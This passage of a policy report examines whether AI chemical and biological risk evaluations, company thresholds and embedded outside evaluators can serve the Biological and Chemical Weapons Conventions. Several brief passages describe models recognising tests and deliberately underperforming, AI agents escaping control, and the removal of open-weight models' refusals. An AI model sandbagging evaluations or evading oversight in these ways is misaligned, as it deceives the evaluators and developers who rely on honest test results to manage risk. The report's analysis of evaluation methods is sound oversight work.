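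These protections are weakest for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. AISI reports that cheap techniques can remove these models' trained refusals, and estimates that the models are four to eight months behind the leading closed ones. An ability that appears in a closed model could therefore be available without safeguards within a year. This gives advisers a practical reason to follow test results even for models that only a few organisations can use.

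### Ratings of biological AI tools

Zakaria's slides for a January 2026 seminar, *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (2026), treat biological AI tools as a different source of threat from chatbots. The tools' abilities that help researchers develop medicines and vaccines could also help someone design a new pathogen or get around existing countermeasures.

RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience created the index she describes. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* continues that work and, as UNIDIR reports, places the tools on a graded scale of risk.

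The index identified more than 1,100 AI-enabled biological tools released worldwide since 2019, according to *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026). This figure shows how quickly the field has grown, but it includes every tool found, not only the dangerous ones. A rating is a judgement about what a skilled user could do with a tool, not a measure of uplift.

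Lee and colleagues tested whether chatbots could supply the expertise needed to use biological tools. They gave seven AI agents (models that can search the web and run software) questions about which tool suits a given job. Many scored around 80 per cent on plain questions, but all did worse when they had to work out what the job required from a realistic research scenario.

The researchers then had agents operate two tools, one that predicts how viral proteins might escape the immune system and one that designs proteins. The agents often succeeded, but most were inconsistent. They tended to fail because they mishandled data or lost track of the task when working without supervision. More biological detail in the instructions did not reliably help, so even an expert might struggle to predict which hints an agent needs. Agents built on closed models also frequently refused, or a filter blocked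 their output, especially when a task involved viral proteins.

The test had no human participants, so it does not measure uplift. Choosing and starting a tool is only the beginning of a design project. But if agents become reliable at these steps, a lack of expertise will no longer keep beginners from using biological tools, and advisers will have to assess chatbots and tools together.

The most striking evidence about the tools themselves comes from ordinary research. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports an August 2026 announcement by Stanford University and the Arc Institute that generative AI had helped to write a complete working genome for the first time. Sixteen of the designs became viruses that infected and killed bacteria, which shows that AI-designed genomes can function. However, trained scientists did this work, and viruses that attack bacteria are far from being weapons.

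### What the companies have concluded

Developers have to decide how to release a model before anyone can run an eight-week trial with it. They therefore publish judgements in system cards, documents that accompany a new model and describe its tests and safeguards. Anthropic's cards use two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2.

CB-1 covers known weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on Anthropic's policy, a model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and use them, with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

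The CB-2 threshold covers novel weapons, and its wording changed in 2026. The earlier text referred to help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a model now meets the threshold only if it can replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, not a substantive change. An outsider could reasonably read the new threshold as harder to meet, since a model might save an expert team months of work without being able to replace its best scientist.

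Anthropic has applied the lower threshold to several recent models. *Section 2* of the notes covers Claude Mythos Preview, the first model Anthropic assessed under a policy adopted in February 2026, and records the company's view that the model had probably crossed CB-1. The policy relies less on whether a model passes or fails a fixed test and more on an overall assessment of risk. One problem with fixed tests was that Claude Mythos Preview had reached the top of the scale on many of them.

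In June 2026, Anthropic treated its next major model, Claude Mythos 5, as having CB-1 capabilities and judged that it did not cross CB-2. The company called the CB-2 decision "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and added that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The following month, Anthropic also placed Claude Opus 5 above CB-1 and below CB-2. It later treated Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities and released it with the same protections, according to the company's transparency page (Anthropic).

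Treating a model as having CB-1 capabilities is a decision about safeguards, which a developer may make as a precaution without having measured those capabilities. OpenAI calls its comparable level for biology and chemistry "High". Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among the developers that added safeguards as a precaution in 2025. That summer, novices in Active Site's study used models from the same three companies and showed no significant gain on the main outcome.

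The companies' precautions are consistent with the trial's result. The interval extends to 2.62, so a real effect remains quite possible, and a company that waits for statistical proof may get it too late. But an adviser who treated the classifications as measurements, like the trial, would be counting the companies' caution as evidence of danger.

Anthropic handled doubt differently at its upper threshold, CB-2. It described the decision on Mythos 5 as much less clear than earlier ones, but concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold. For an adviser interested in what governments or well-funded groups could do, the statement about "well-resourced threat actors" may be more useful than the classification. That statement is still the company's judgement and not the result of a trial with such actors, which would be very hard to arrange.

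Anthropic's conclusions differ by model. It judged that the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 would give only limited help to people who otherwise lack the ability to make such weapons, but was uncertain how much the model might speed up the work of people with expertise. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic concluded that the model was no more capable overall than the company's strongest existing model. An adviser who followed only the newest release could therefore miss the most capable model.

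The published evidence on CB-2 is hard to follow from one model to the next. MCNAIR reviewed what Anthropic had made public about Claude Mythos 5.1, a later version that the company also judged to be below the threshold. The reviewers point out that the company depends on evaluations that take a lot of human work. The newest automated CB-2 test they knew of was a genetic sequence design task in the Opus 4.8 card from May. Evaluations with experts are probably better suited to the question, but they are slow to repeat.

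### Less evidence on chemistry, and from few countries

An adviser to the BWC could use almost everything described so far, but an adviser to the CWC would have much less to use, because the laboratory trial, the computer tasks, the comparison of written protocols, the tool index and the test of agents are all about biology. The evidence on chemistry comes from AISI's question sets, which show that models know a great deal. AISI describes the models' performance in chemistry as "quickly catching up", but its report gives no figure for chemistry comparable to the 4.7 for novices writing protocols in biology.

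The company thresholds do not fill this gap. CB-1 covers chemical "and/or" biological weapons, so a model can qualify on biology alone. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, but readers cannot tell from that alone whether the company is worried about the model's chemical capabilities.

The imbalance probably exists because evaluators most fear contagious agents, which, unlike chemicals, could spread far beyond where they are released. Those priorities are sensible for a company, but they do not suit the OPCW, which is concerned with chemical weapons of any size. If the OPCW's working group repeated its study today, these evaluations would add little to its evidence on chemistry.

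AISI found that safeguards had improved most against biological misuse and that jailbreaks were often much easier to find for other kinds of malicious request. It does not give a separate figure for chemical weapons. Testing how long it takes to bypass a model's chemistry safeguards would cost much less than a laboratory trial, and the OPCW could use the result directly.

All of these results come from organisations in the United States and the United Kingdom. NTI's planned reporting template may make them easier to compare with results from China and the European Union.

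In November 2026 the United Kingdom set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, Hindustan Times reports. The lab is meant to use AI to speed up medical research and to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon.

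## Whether evaluations answer the questions the treaties ask

Four questions for science advisers to ask about a new development follow from the way the BWC and the CWC work, though neither treaty lists such questions. Does it make new agents or chemicals possible? Does it open routes to a weapon that avoid existing controls? Does it reduce the skill or resources needed for a weapon? Does it change the signs outsiders could use to detect a weapons programme?

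The OPCW's AI working group had a similar task. Its terms of reference, as given in the OPCW report, required members to establish "what can be done now that was not possible before" and how AI might affect verification.

### The four questions and the tests that bear on them

A newly discovered agent changes what inspectors need to be able to identify and doctors to treat, though it does not change the law. According to the OPCW report, known chemical warfare agents have thousands of possible chemical relatives that may be about as lethal but fall outside current controls.

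Benchmarks are poor evidence about new agents, because somebody must already know the answer to every question, and a model could score full marks without being able to invent anything. Tests of design tools are better evidence if somebody makes the design and checks that it works, as the Stanford and Arc Institute team did with viruses that infect bacteria. No responsible laboratory would do the same with a design for a weapon. Advisers will therefore have only predictions about dangerous designs, and will have to judge how far laboratory results from harmless ones apply to them.

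One study comes close to directly answering an adviser's question about routes around controls. Companies that sell laboratory-made DNA use software to screen their orders. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* describes an October 2025 paper in the journal *Science* in which researchers found that some AI-redesigned protein sequences could evade this software in computer-based tests. The researchers did not show that the redesigned proteins would be dangerous. Screening companies wrote and distributed fixes before the paper appeared.

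An adviser could use that result almost as it stands, because it concerns one identifiable control, one way around it and a remedy. The BWC does not require DNA screening, but speakers at UNIDIR's August 2026 event in Geneva discussed screening tools as a way to support States Parties' national measures under Article IV. The result also went out of date quickly, so the adviser would want to know how the software performs with the fixes installed and whether every supplier has installed them.

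The closest equivalent for the CWC would be a search by synthesis software for routes that use no scheduled ingredients, as the OPCW group proposed in Recommendation 14. A trial with chatbot users would not reveal such routes. In Active Site's laboratory trial, for example, participants chose materials from an inventory, so they did not have to go through a supplier or licensing officer.

Most evaluations address the question about skill and resources, but they concentrate on skill, so evidence about resources has to come from ordinary research. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, connected the AI model GPT-5 to an automated laboratory and tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures in six rounds. The cost of making a standard test protein fell by about 40 per cent, from $698 to $422 per gram. Those costs cover only the reaction ingredients, and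 people still had to keep the laboratory running. A before-and-after comparison also cannot separate the model's contribution from the laboratory's. Still, cost per gram is closer to what a government would want to know than a beginner's test score.

Biological weapons programmes were hard to recognise long before AI, because a weapons plant may look ordinary from the outside. In 1979 anthrax killed dozens of people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, and officials blamed contaminated meat. Investigators later mapped where the victims had been and found that the cases lay in a line downwind of a military plant.

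AI could make such a programme even harder to detect. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Bold New Bioweapons* raises the possibility that somebody could hire a biotechnology contractor in a neutral country to design or test part of a weapon without the contractor knowing its purpose. The OPCW working group expects signs of misuse to appear increasingly on digital platforms, but this expectation, like the paper's warning, is based on reasoning rather than measurement.

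AI may also create new signs. Automated laboratories can keep digital records of every job, and researchers in Hamburg are developing an AI model to detect when someone has swapped the bacterial strain in an industrial process. UNIDIR describes the Hamburg work as early-stage research.

The usual evaluations score the quality of a chatbot's answers. They don't measure whether its help changes the signs of a weapons programme, for example by making some purchases or specialist hires unnecessary. To measure that, evaluators would first need to know which signs matter. UNIDIR (2023) offers an illustrative list of activities that could indicate whether a state is complying with the BWC, and the International Science Council (2025) recommends that States Parties agree on a set of indicators and feasible scenarios. Evaluators could then test against that set.

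| Question about a development | Evaluations that bear on it | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Does it make new agents or chemicals possible? | Tests of design tools, with laboratory checks on harmless designs; expert red-teaming | Benchmarks cover only known answers; nobody can safely confirm a dangerous design |
| Does it open routes outside existing controls? | Tests of DNA-order screening; searches by synthesis software for routes with unlisted ingredients | Little or nothing published on chemistry; results expire when suppliers update their controls |
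| Does it reduce the skill or resources needed? | Benchmarks, controlled trials and tests of AI agents | Few results for trained teams, for chemistry, or for cost and scale |
| Does it change the signs of a programme? | None of the usual kinds; exercises with remote laboratories could help | No agreed list of signs to test against |

Evaluators have put most of their effort into the question about skill. They have produced hardly any test results on the question about signs, which matters most to anyone trying to verify a treaty.

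### Purpose and ability

The general purpose criterion gives sceptics an argument that would make the table pointless. Put as a series of steps, it runs:

1. The treaties ban purposes.
2. A capability evaluation measures an ability.
3. An ability does not show anybody's purpose.
4. Capability evaluations are therefore irrelevant to the treaties.

The treaties define what they ban by its purpose, and NTI's *The INTENT Framework* (2025) counts this as a strength of the BWC, because a definition based on intent can adapt to any new technology. Both treaties also require States Parties to review science, and the BWC requires each of them to prevent weapons work on its territory. A government cannot meet those duties by waiting until it knows somebody's purpose.

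Evaluations measure ability, not intent. Active Site's participants grew cells because they had joined a study, so their success or failure is not evidence of what they or anyone else intended.

Ability alone is weak evidence that a state has a weapons programme. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Biology's Tectonic Shifts and Novel Risks* cites the weapons historian Seth Carus's estimate that at most eight states had biological weapons programmes at any one time between 1915 and 2015. Suppose that eight of 190 countries had one today and that all 190 could use the same powerful AI model. An investigator who picked a country because it had access to the model would have about a 4 per cent chance of finding a programme, the same as by picking at random.

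Records of how people use a model can reveal more about their purpose than tests of the model can. Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, reports that Anthropic disclosed five cases in which users hid their countries while asking its Claude model for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. Hiding a location is suspicious, but people also do it to use a service not offered where they live, and some peaceful research involves similar questions. Even so, an investigator could learn more about purpose from these five cases than from any benchmark score.

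The sceptic is right on all three points, but the conclusion follows only if advisers can use nothing except evidence about purpose. That would be true if their job were to decide whether a state had broken the treaty. But according to UNIDIR, speakers at the August event agreed that the BWC mechanism should remain "strictly advisory", and Pugwash lists verification and science review as separate pillars of the treaty. An adviser can report that proteins have become easier to design without accusing anyone of breaking the treaty.

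Judging compliance requires other kinds of evidence. Paxton and Yassif (2025), in *Enhancing Transparency for Bioscience Research and Development*, group the options for transparency into collecting and analysing data, procedures to support that work, and institutions to house it. AI evaluations supply none of the data about a particular country's laboratories that a transparency system would need. Better evaluations would also not fix what NTI considers the BWC's critical weakness, which is the difficulty of proving malicious intent and the resulting lack of a verification mechanism.

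In practice, advice about ability is harder to separate from judgements about purpose than this reply suggests. The BWC allows a government to hold an agent only if peaceful purposes justify the type and the amount. If software became so good at predicting how a vaccine would perform that researchers no longer had to grow much of the pathogen, a government that still grew large amounts would find it harder to justify them as peaceful, even though nobody had learned anything new about its intentions.

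If AI gave thousands of ordinary laboratories good reasons to make unusual proteins, an unusual protein would be a weaker sign of a weapons programme. Shifts like this would matter most in biodefence, where governments study dangerous agents in order to protect people from them. *Advancing transparency and building trust in biodefense* (2022), an account of research led by Filippa Lentzos at King's College London, notes that it is hard to say where prohibited activity begins when intent is unclear.

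So the objection holds against citing an evaluation as proof of a breach, but not against using one to describe how a technology is changing. An adviser who does the latter should still expect governments to use the description in arguments about compliance.

### Tests on novices, treaties for states

A more serious difficulty is that many evaluations study non-experts, while both treaties are mainly promises by states about their own conduct. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, observe that many researchers and policymakers focus on how much AI can help non-experts. Non-experts are still relevant to the BWC, which requires states to prevent private weapons work.

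*The Biological Weapons Paradox* (2025) asks whether advances in biology will lead to a new arms race. A government deciding whether to join one would want to know whether the weapon would be useful, whether the work could stay secret and how many specialists it would require. A trial with undergraduates provides at best weak evidence about the number of specialists and none about usefulness or secrecy.

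Some people expect the difference between states and amateurs to shrink. The Combating Terrorism Center quotes a 2020 article by Kenneth Wickiser and co-authors, who wrote that engineering biological agents takes less education and skill as the technology improves, and that in the past only states had the resources to develop and use such weapons. If they are right, results for novices will become more important. But easier techniques would also help states, and could let them use smaller teams. Western intelligence agencies failed to identify the Soviet Union's large covert programme, and a much smaller one would presumably be even harder to find.

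A trial designed with states in mind would recruit small teams of trained scientists, give half of them an AI model, and record how many days and how many people each team needed to finish a harmless project. Such a trial would be expensive, and with only a few teams the result would be imprecise. An adviser would still learn more about a government programme from it than from another trial with beginners.

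Without such trials, a null result for novices should not be taken as reassurance about everyone, as an invented example shows. Suppose a project has one planning step and two laboratory steps, and all three must succeed. A novice with a 30 per cent chance at each step finishes 2.7 per cent of the time. An AI model that doubles the chance of success at planning raises this to 5.4 per cent.

If somebody is just as weak at planning but succeeds at each laboratory step 90 per cent of the time, the same model raises their chance of finishing from about 24 per cent to about 49 per cent. In groups of 77, the size of the AI group in Active Site's trial, about two novices would finish without the model and four with it, compared with 19 and 37 skilled participants. A trial would probably detect the skilled group's gain but miss the novices', although the model gave both groups the same help.

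A skilled person who already planned well might instead gain very little from the model. Either a null result or a large gain for novices therefore leaves the question about experts open.

The models often gave Active Site's participants wrong advice. A trained scientist should recognise more of it as wrong, so a model that misleads a beginner might still save an expert time. Active Site did not test this.

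People with basic training fall between these groups and may matter more than either. Jia and colleagues argue that the simplest path to misuse requires only foundational laboratory skills, and that biosecurity specialists rely too much on inexperience as a barrier. Their view is worth hearing because it draws on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, but it is not a measurement. Michael Imperiale, an emeritus professor of microbiology at the University of Michigan, puts more weight on skill. According to the Hindustan Times, he thinks getting from genetic material to a working virus is not simple.

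The two views conflict less than they seem to, because a person can have basic skills and still be poor at rescuing a failed experiment. An evaluation could test this by recruiting people with a year or two of laboratory experience. Active Site's trial cannot settle the question because it recruited only beginners.

### What a company threshold means for a treaty

An adviser could also mistake a model reaching a company's threshold for a legal or diplomatic event. When Anthropic treats a model as able to help people make known weapons, it adds safeguards. Anthropic is not a party to either treaty, and a company's classification of a model does not mean that a State Party has broken its treaty obligations.

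The treaties already cover weapons designed with AI, so a company's classification of a model does not widen their scope. NTI concludes that the BWC's definition of a weapon does not need rewriting, and that the remaining work is to put it into practice. States Parties can record a shared understanding about AI at a Review Conference, whether or not any model has crossed a company's threshold.

A government might argue that another State Party had neglected its duty to prevent weapons work by allowing a company to sell a model that was dangerous by the company's own threshold. The argument is not absurd, but it would depend on what the other government had known and which precautions it had required, and the company's assessment of the model would not establish either.

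Thresholds are also a poor guide to which models deserve an adviser's attention. Anthropic's lower threshold concerns help with serious potential for catastrophic damage, but under the CWC a toxic chemical used to murder even one person is a chemical weapon. A model well below the threshold could still help someone commit such a murder. A company can also reword its threshold, as Anthropic did with its upper one in 2026, and the same model may then be classified differently.

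An adviser can reasonably treat a threshold as a reason to ask for the test results behind it. Those results may answer one of the four questions even if the classification does not.

### Placing a result on an acquisition path

Advisers need a way to see how much of a weapons programme a given test covers. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, uses a method called acquisition-path analysis, in which analysts set out the plausible ways a state could obtain the material for a nuclear weapon and then work out where inspectors might notice.

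VERTIC, a non-profit that specialises in verifying treaties, and King's College London have applied the same logic to hypothetical biological weapons scenarios. According to UNIDIR, they first mapped pathways from acquiring an agent to turning it into a weapon. They then identified "observables", things an outsider might notice along each pathway, and assessed how well different monitoring and verification measures would detect them.

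The team also tried the approach on the BWC's existing confidence-building measures, the annual reports that governments submit, and found important practical gaps. UNIDIR takes this to show how much detail is needed to compare measures by the confidence they give, their intrusiveness and their cost. For instance, an inspector can learn more by visiting a site than by reading a form, but the visit costs more and exposes more of the host's secrets.

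The same kind of map can help an adviser to place an AI evaluation. A much simplified path might have four stages:

- organising people, money and premises
- obtaining an agent
- producing it in quantity
- turning it into a usable weapon

In Active Site's trial, AI gave novices no significant advantage on the core tasks. These tasks served as a harmless model of building a virus, so the trial belongs to the stage of obtaining an agent. It covers only part of that stage, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and because building a virus is not the only way to obtain an agent. It did not test the other three stages. The result therefore does not show that AI makes no difference to a weapons programme, and a large gain would not have shown that a novice could complete one.

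The trial also shows very little about observables, because the participants did not have to buy anything. However, their conversations with the models are a kind of trace that an older weapons programme could not have left. Anthropic presumably found its five suspicious cases in similar records. Companies, rather than inspectors, hold these records.

For each stage, an adviser can ask whether AI makes the work easier and whether it removes a sign that an outsider would have noticed. Active Site's result is partial evidence on the first question, for novices obtaining an agent. The DNA screening study covers the same stage but bears on the second question, because a supplier's alert is such a sign and the redesigned sequences prevented it.

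The method has limits that matter more in biology than in the nuclear field. Every path to a nuclear weapon requires enriched uranium or plutonium, which are rare and which inspectors can measure. Biological weapons have no equivalent bottleneck, so analysts can never be sure that they have listed every path. Help at one stage also matters only if that stage was holding the programme back. If a government already had the agent but could not produce it in quantity, even a large uplift in obtaining agents would hardly bring it closer to a weapon.

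The later stages, producing an agent and turning it into a weapon, will probably remain the least tested. A realistic exercise would be dangerous to run and to publish, and even one with a harmless substitute might teach something to people who would misuse it. For these stages, advisers will have to rely largely on the judgement of people who have worked in biodefence. The OPCW's board already has members from defence laboratories, and the proposed BWC committee could too.

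## Whether results from companies and national institutes can be trusted and shared

A test that answers an adviser's question well can still be of little use in a treaty meeting, because most governments cannot check the result and may not trust the company or government that produced it.

### Companies that test their own models

A developer that tests its own model decides how much effort to put into drawing out its capabilities, and also writes the summary of the results. Those results can be biased toward reassurance even if everyone is honest, because a team will look for a mistake in the test after an alarming score but may not look as hard after a reassuring one.

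The danger is greatest when a conclusion rests on judgement. MCNAIR's reviewers found that Anthropic relied largely on subjective evidence to assess the chemical and biological risk from Claude Mythos 5.1. They also noted that the company had disclosed no outside assessment of the non-public data. They want a third party to see all the data behind the decision, ask the company follow-up questions and publish its own conclusions. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI developers, urges Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk.

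Anthropic gave the UK AI Security Institute an early version of a model in 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). Outside testers sent requests to models on the company's servers, under a setting that stopped Anthropic from storing the requests. They then gave Anthropic summaries of their first findings so that it could try to reproduce them. An institute with this access can learn what a model does, but it learns little about how the company reached its own conclusions. Few countries have an institute with even this much access.

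In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let in "embedded evaluators", outside staff who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. The promises followed an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control".

The companies and evaluators then argued over what that meant. On 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, according to a Reuters investigation carried by The Indian Express as *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The account comes from unnamed people, and Anthropic denies that the account fits all of its discussions. Reuters also saw a contract that bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

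CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access that Anthropic had settled on by 15 October. METR has the highest level, and six of its staff use Anthropic's hardware and internal systems. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can demand narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits.

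SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, has the lowest level and needs the company's approval to publish. This is a problem for treaty advisers because the evaluator whose subject matters most to them has the weakest rights. If Anthropic approves a favourable review, readers will not know whether it would have approved a critical one. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after this review.

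OpenAI announced its own arrangements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table draws on CNA for Anthropic's evaluators and on ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* for OpenAI's. "Alignment" means whether a model does what its developers intend.

| Evaluator | Company | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices |
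| SecureBio | Anthropic | Chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report |
| Faculty, part of Accenture | Anthropic | Model evaluations, adversarial testing and alignment |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Analysis of models during training |
| METR | OpenAI | Alignment and monitoring in the largest reinforcement learning run |
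| Transluce | OpenAI | Gaps in the company's own alignment tests |

Only SecureBio's task is specifically about chemical and biological weapons. The new access grew out of incidents in which AI agents escaped control, so it mostly serves people who worry about such incidents.

Critics also think OpenAI has delivered less than it promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners and notes that OpenAI did this voluntarily, but he too concludes that the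 program falls short of the pledge.

Financial ties between companies and their evaluators are another weakness. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Yet Anthropic pays Accenture, its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* that Anthropic and Accenture also run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has published an open letter against such ties. Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026).

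Laws may make evaluators' access less dependent on companies' goodwill. Signatories to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already have to give qualified evaluators adequate access, information and time. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an Illinois law that will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent compliance audits from January 2028 and publish summaries. These audits might establish only that a company followed its own rules. In June 2026, Amodei called for mandatory outside testing in four areas, including biological weapons, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Such testing would come closer than compliance audits to what the treaties need.

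A company's own evidence still has value, and it deserves more trust when publishing it harms the company. In its August risk report, for example, Anthropic disclosed that its filters against biological weapons content had been off for eleven months on platforms where outside contractors rate its models' answers. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* puts the number of contractors at about 50,000 and the number of exchanges at nearly 133 million. The same fault had stopped the filters from recording alerts.

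Another model searched the old exchanges for Anthropic and flagged 1,197. All but 62 came from the company's staff or from red-teaming. People read those 62 and found no clearly malicious use, although a handful could have served either peaceful or harmful ends. Anthropic still raised its estimate of chemical and biological risk from very low to low but not negligible.

A company seems to have little to gain by inventing such a story, and an adviser could not have learned about the filters from anyone else. The discovery also made Anthropic think it more likely that there are similar faults it has not found.

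### Honest testers with different answers

Two competent teams can test the same model and report very different scores. If a model has a 30 per cent chance of solving a problem at each attempt, a team that allows one attempt will report 30 per cent. A team that allows five independent attempts and counts any success will report 83 per cent. Both figures are correct, but an adviser who does not know how many attempts each team allowed could mistake the difference for a large increase in ability.

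Tools make the differences larger. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) says that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots and only asked them questions. Newer models can also search databases and run software for hours. Testers who withhold those tools may underestimate what a determined user could get from a model.

Test results can also overstate the protection that safeguards provide. Someone who tested Anthropic's filters on its public service would have learned nothing about the contractors' platforms, where the filters were off. A claim about safeguards therefore needs evidence of both where the company applies them and how well they work.

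Fixed benchmarks avoid some of these problems, which is one reason companies use so many of them. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* counted the tests in companies' model documents. Benchmarks made up about 40 per cent of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50 per cent of OpenAI's and 80 per cent of Google DeepMind's. It found that companies gave too little information about the other kinds of test for readers to interpret the results. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test is among the three most common benchmarks, so a flaw in it would mislead everyone who relies on its results.

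Some models also recognise when they are being tested, and this can change what they do. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) refers to the organisation's joint work with OpenAI, which demonstrated the effect. That work concerned models that might deceive their developers rather than models that help with biology, but the worry applies to both. A model that inferred that a high score would lead to restrictions could do badly on purpose, and its developers might report the low score in good faith.

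The usual remedy is to watch a model throughout its development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues against testing only the final version, shortly before release. The argument is strongest for harm that a model might do inside the company developing it. For misuse by the public, the final version is what matters, so late tests can be more useful to a treaty adviser than Apollo's argument might suggest.

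Advisers should also demand more evidence for a claim that a model cannot help than for a claim that it can. If a model completes a hard task under observation, and nobody gave it the answer beforehand, it can do the task. If it fails, the testers may have prompted it poorly or withheld a tool, or the model may have deliberately underperformed. Brent and McKelvey warn that inadequate benchmarks can create a false sense of security.

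Governments have started to compare their methods. An international network of AI safety institutes formed in November 2024, and several of its members have tested the same models together. The pilot exercise tested an open-weight model from Meta on its academic knowledge, its tendency to invent facts and its performance in different languages. Later exercises tested AI agents. The lessons were mostly about method. Institutes have to agree on prompts, settings and scoring before they can compare results, because small differences in any of these can change a score.

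The network's public exercises have not covered chemical or biological weapons, and experience with fraud or translation may not carry over to a subject in which institutes can't freely share test questions. The exercises still suggest a practical way to address the measurement problem, which is for two institutes to test a model separately and publish their settings. Agreement between their results is much better evidence than one precise-looking score, and the adviser can use any disagreement to judge how uncertain the result is.

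### What an adviser can learn from a redacted result

A chemist checking whether a model gives dangerous help would ask to read the question and the answer, but a correct answer is an information hazard. Companies also keep trade secrets, and Anthropic gives computing power and training as examples of commercially sensitive subjects. A government institute may have classified its results.

Each reason for withholding results needs a different remedy. Dangerous technical information stays dangerous for years, so only a few people should ever read it. A trade secret about last year's model may have lost most of its value, so delaying its release could be enough. Classified results are the hardest to share, because a government may be protecting the way it obtained them and the evaluator has no power to release them.

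The categories also overlap. A person who knows the AI companies' past dealings with evaluators told Reuters that outsiders may need the same information to judge a risk that a company considers crucial intellectual property. A likely example is how a company trained a model on biology.

The OPCW is in a better position than the BWC to receive sensitive results. The CWC has an annex on confidential information, and the OPCW classifies sensitive material by level and restricts it to people who need it for their work. The annex was designed mainly for information that States Parties would reveal about their own chemical industries and military sites. An AI company would probably have to submit results through its government or make a special arrangement with the Director-General. Members of the Scientific Advisory Board also have other employers, and a company would want to know who those are.

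The draft BWC mechanism has no procedure for secret documents, and adding one would solve only part of the problem. The Review Group is open to an expert from every State Party, so anything it reads could reach nearly 190 governments, including any with a hidden weapons programme. The smaller Reporting Committee could keep a secret more easily, but the other States Parties would have to trust its account of what it had read.

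Most advisers will therefore work from redacted summaries. A good summary can state which model version the evaluators tested, who paid for the study, what the participants did, what the comparison was and how uncertain the result is. None of these details helps anyone make a weapon. Active Site could publish far more about its trial because its tasks were harmless.

Readers cannot tell from a summary whether the hidden questions were good, whether the testers tried hard or whether the missing pages support the conclusion. Somebody who has read everything can vouch for these points, but readers then have to trust that person. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims. That would suit a treaty body, because a finding such as "the reviewer saw all the data and could not confirm the claim" is useful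 even when the data are left out.

Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse shows how important missing details can be. Besides the five cases in which users had hidden their countries, the company found about 35 distinct research efforts of possible concern in 30 days. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, Anthropic described the people in the five cases as working scientists but did not name their institutions or countries. The company could not be certain whether they intended harm.

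Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before its release, was much less cautious. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, he calls the findings "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using advanced AI. He may be right, but the published version leaves out the details a reader would need to judge. A government also cannot tell from it whether any of the scientists work on its territory, where the BWC obliges it to prevent weapons work. Anthropic had reason to withhold the countries' names, since naming one would have amounted to a public accusation based on uncertain evidence.

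Some techniques reduce how much others must trust an evaluator who keeps test questions secret. Before a test, the evaluator can publish a digital fingerprint of the question file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. If a dispute arose later, a few experts from different countries could open the file and confirm that it still matches the code. Everyone else would then know that nobody had changed the questions, but would not know whether the questions were well designed.

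The OPCW's chemists have similar difficulty persuading States Parties to share data. According to the OPCW's *Summary of the Fifth Meeting* (2025), a temporary working group on chemical forensics considered a method called local differential privacy, in which contributors add random noise to their data before sending it.

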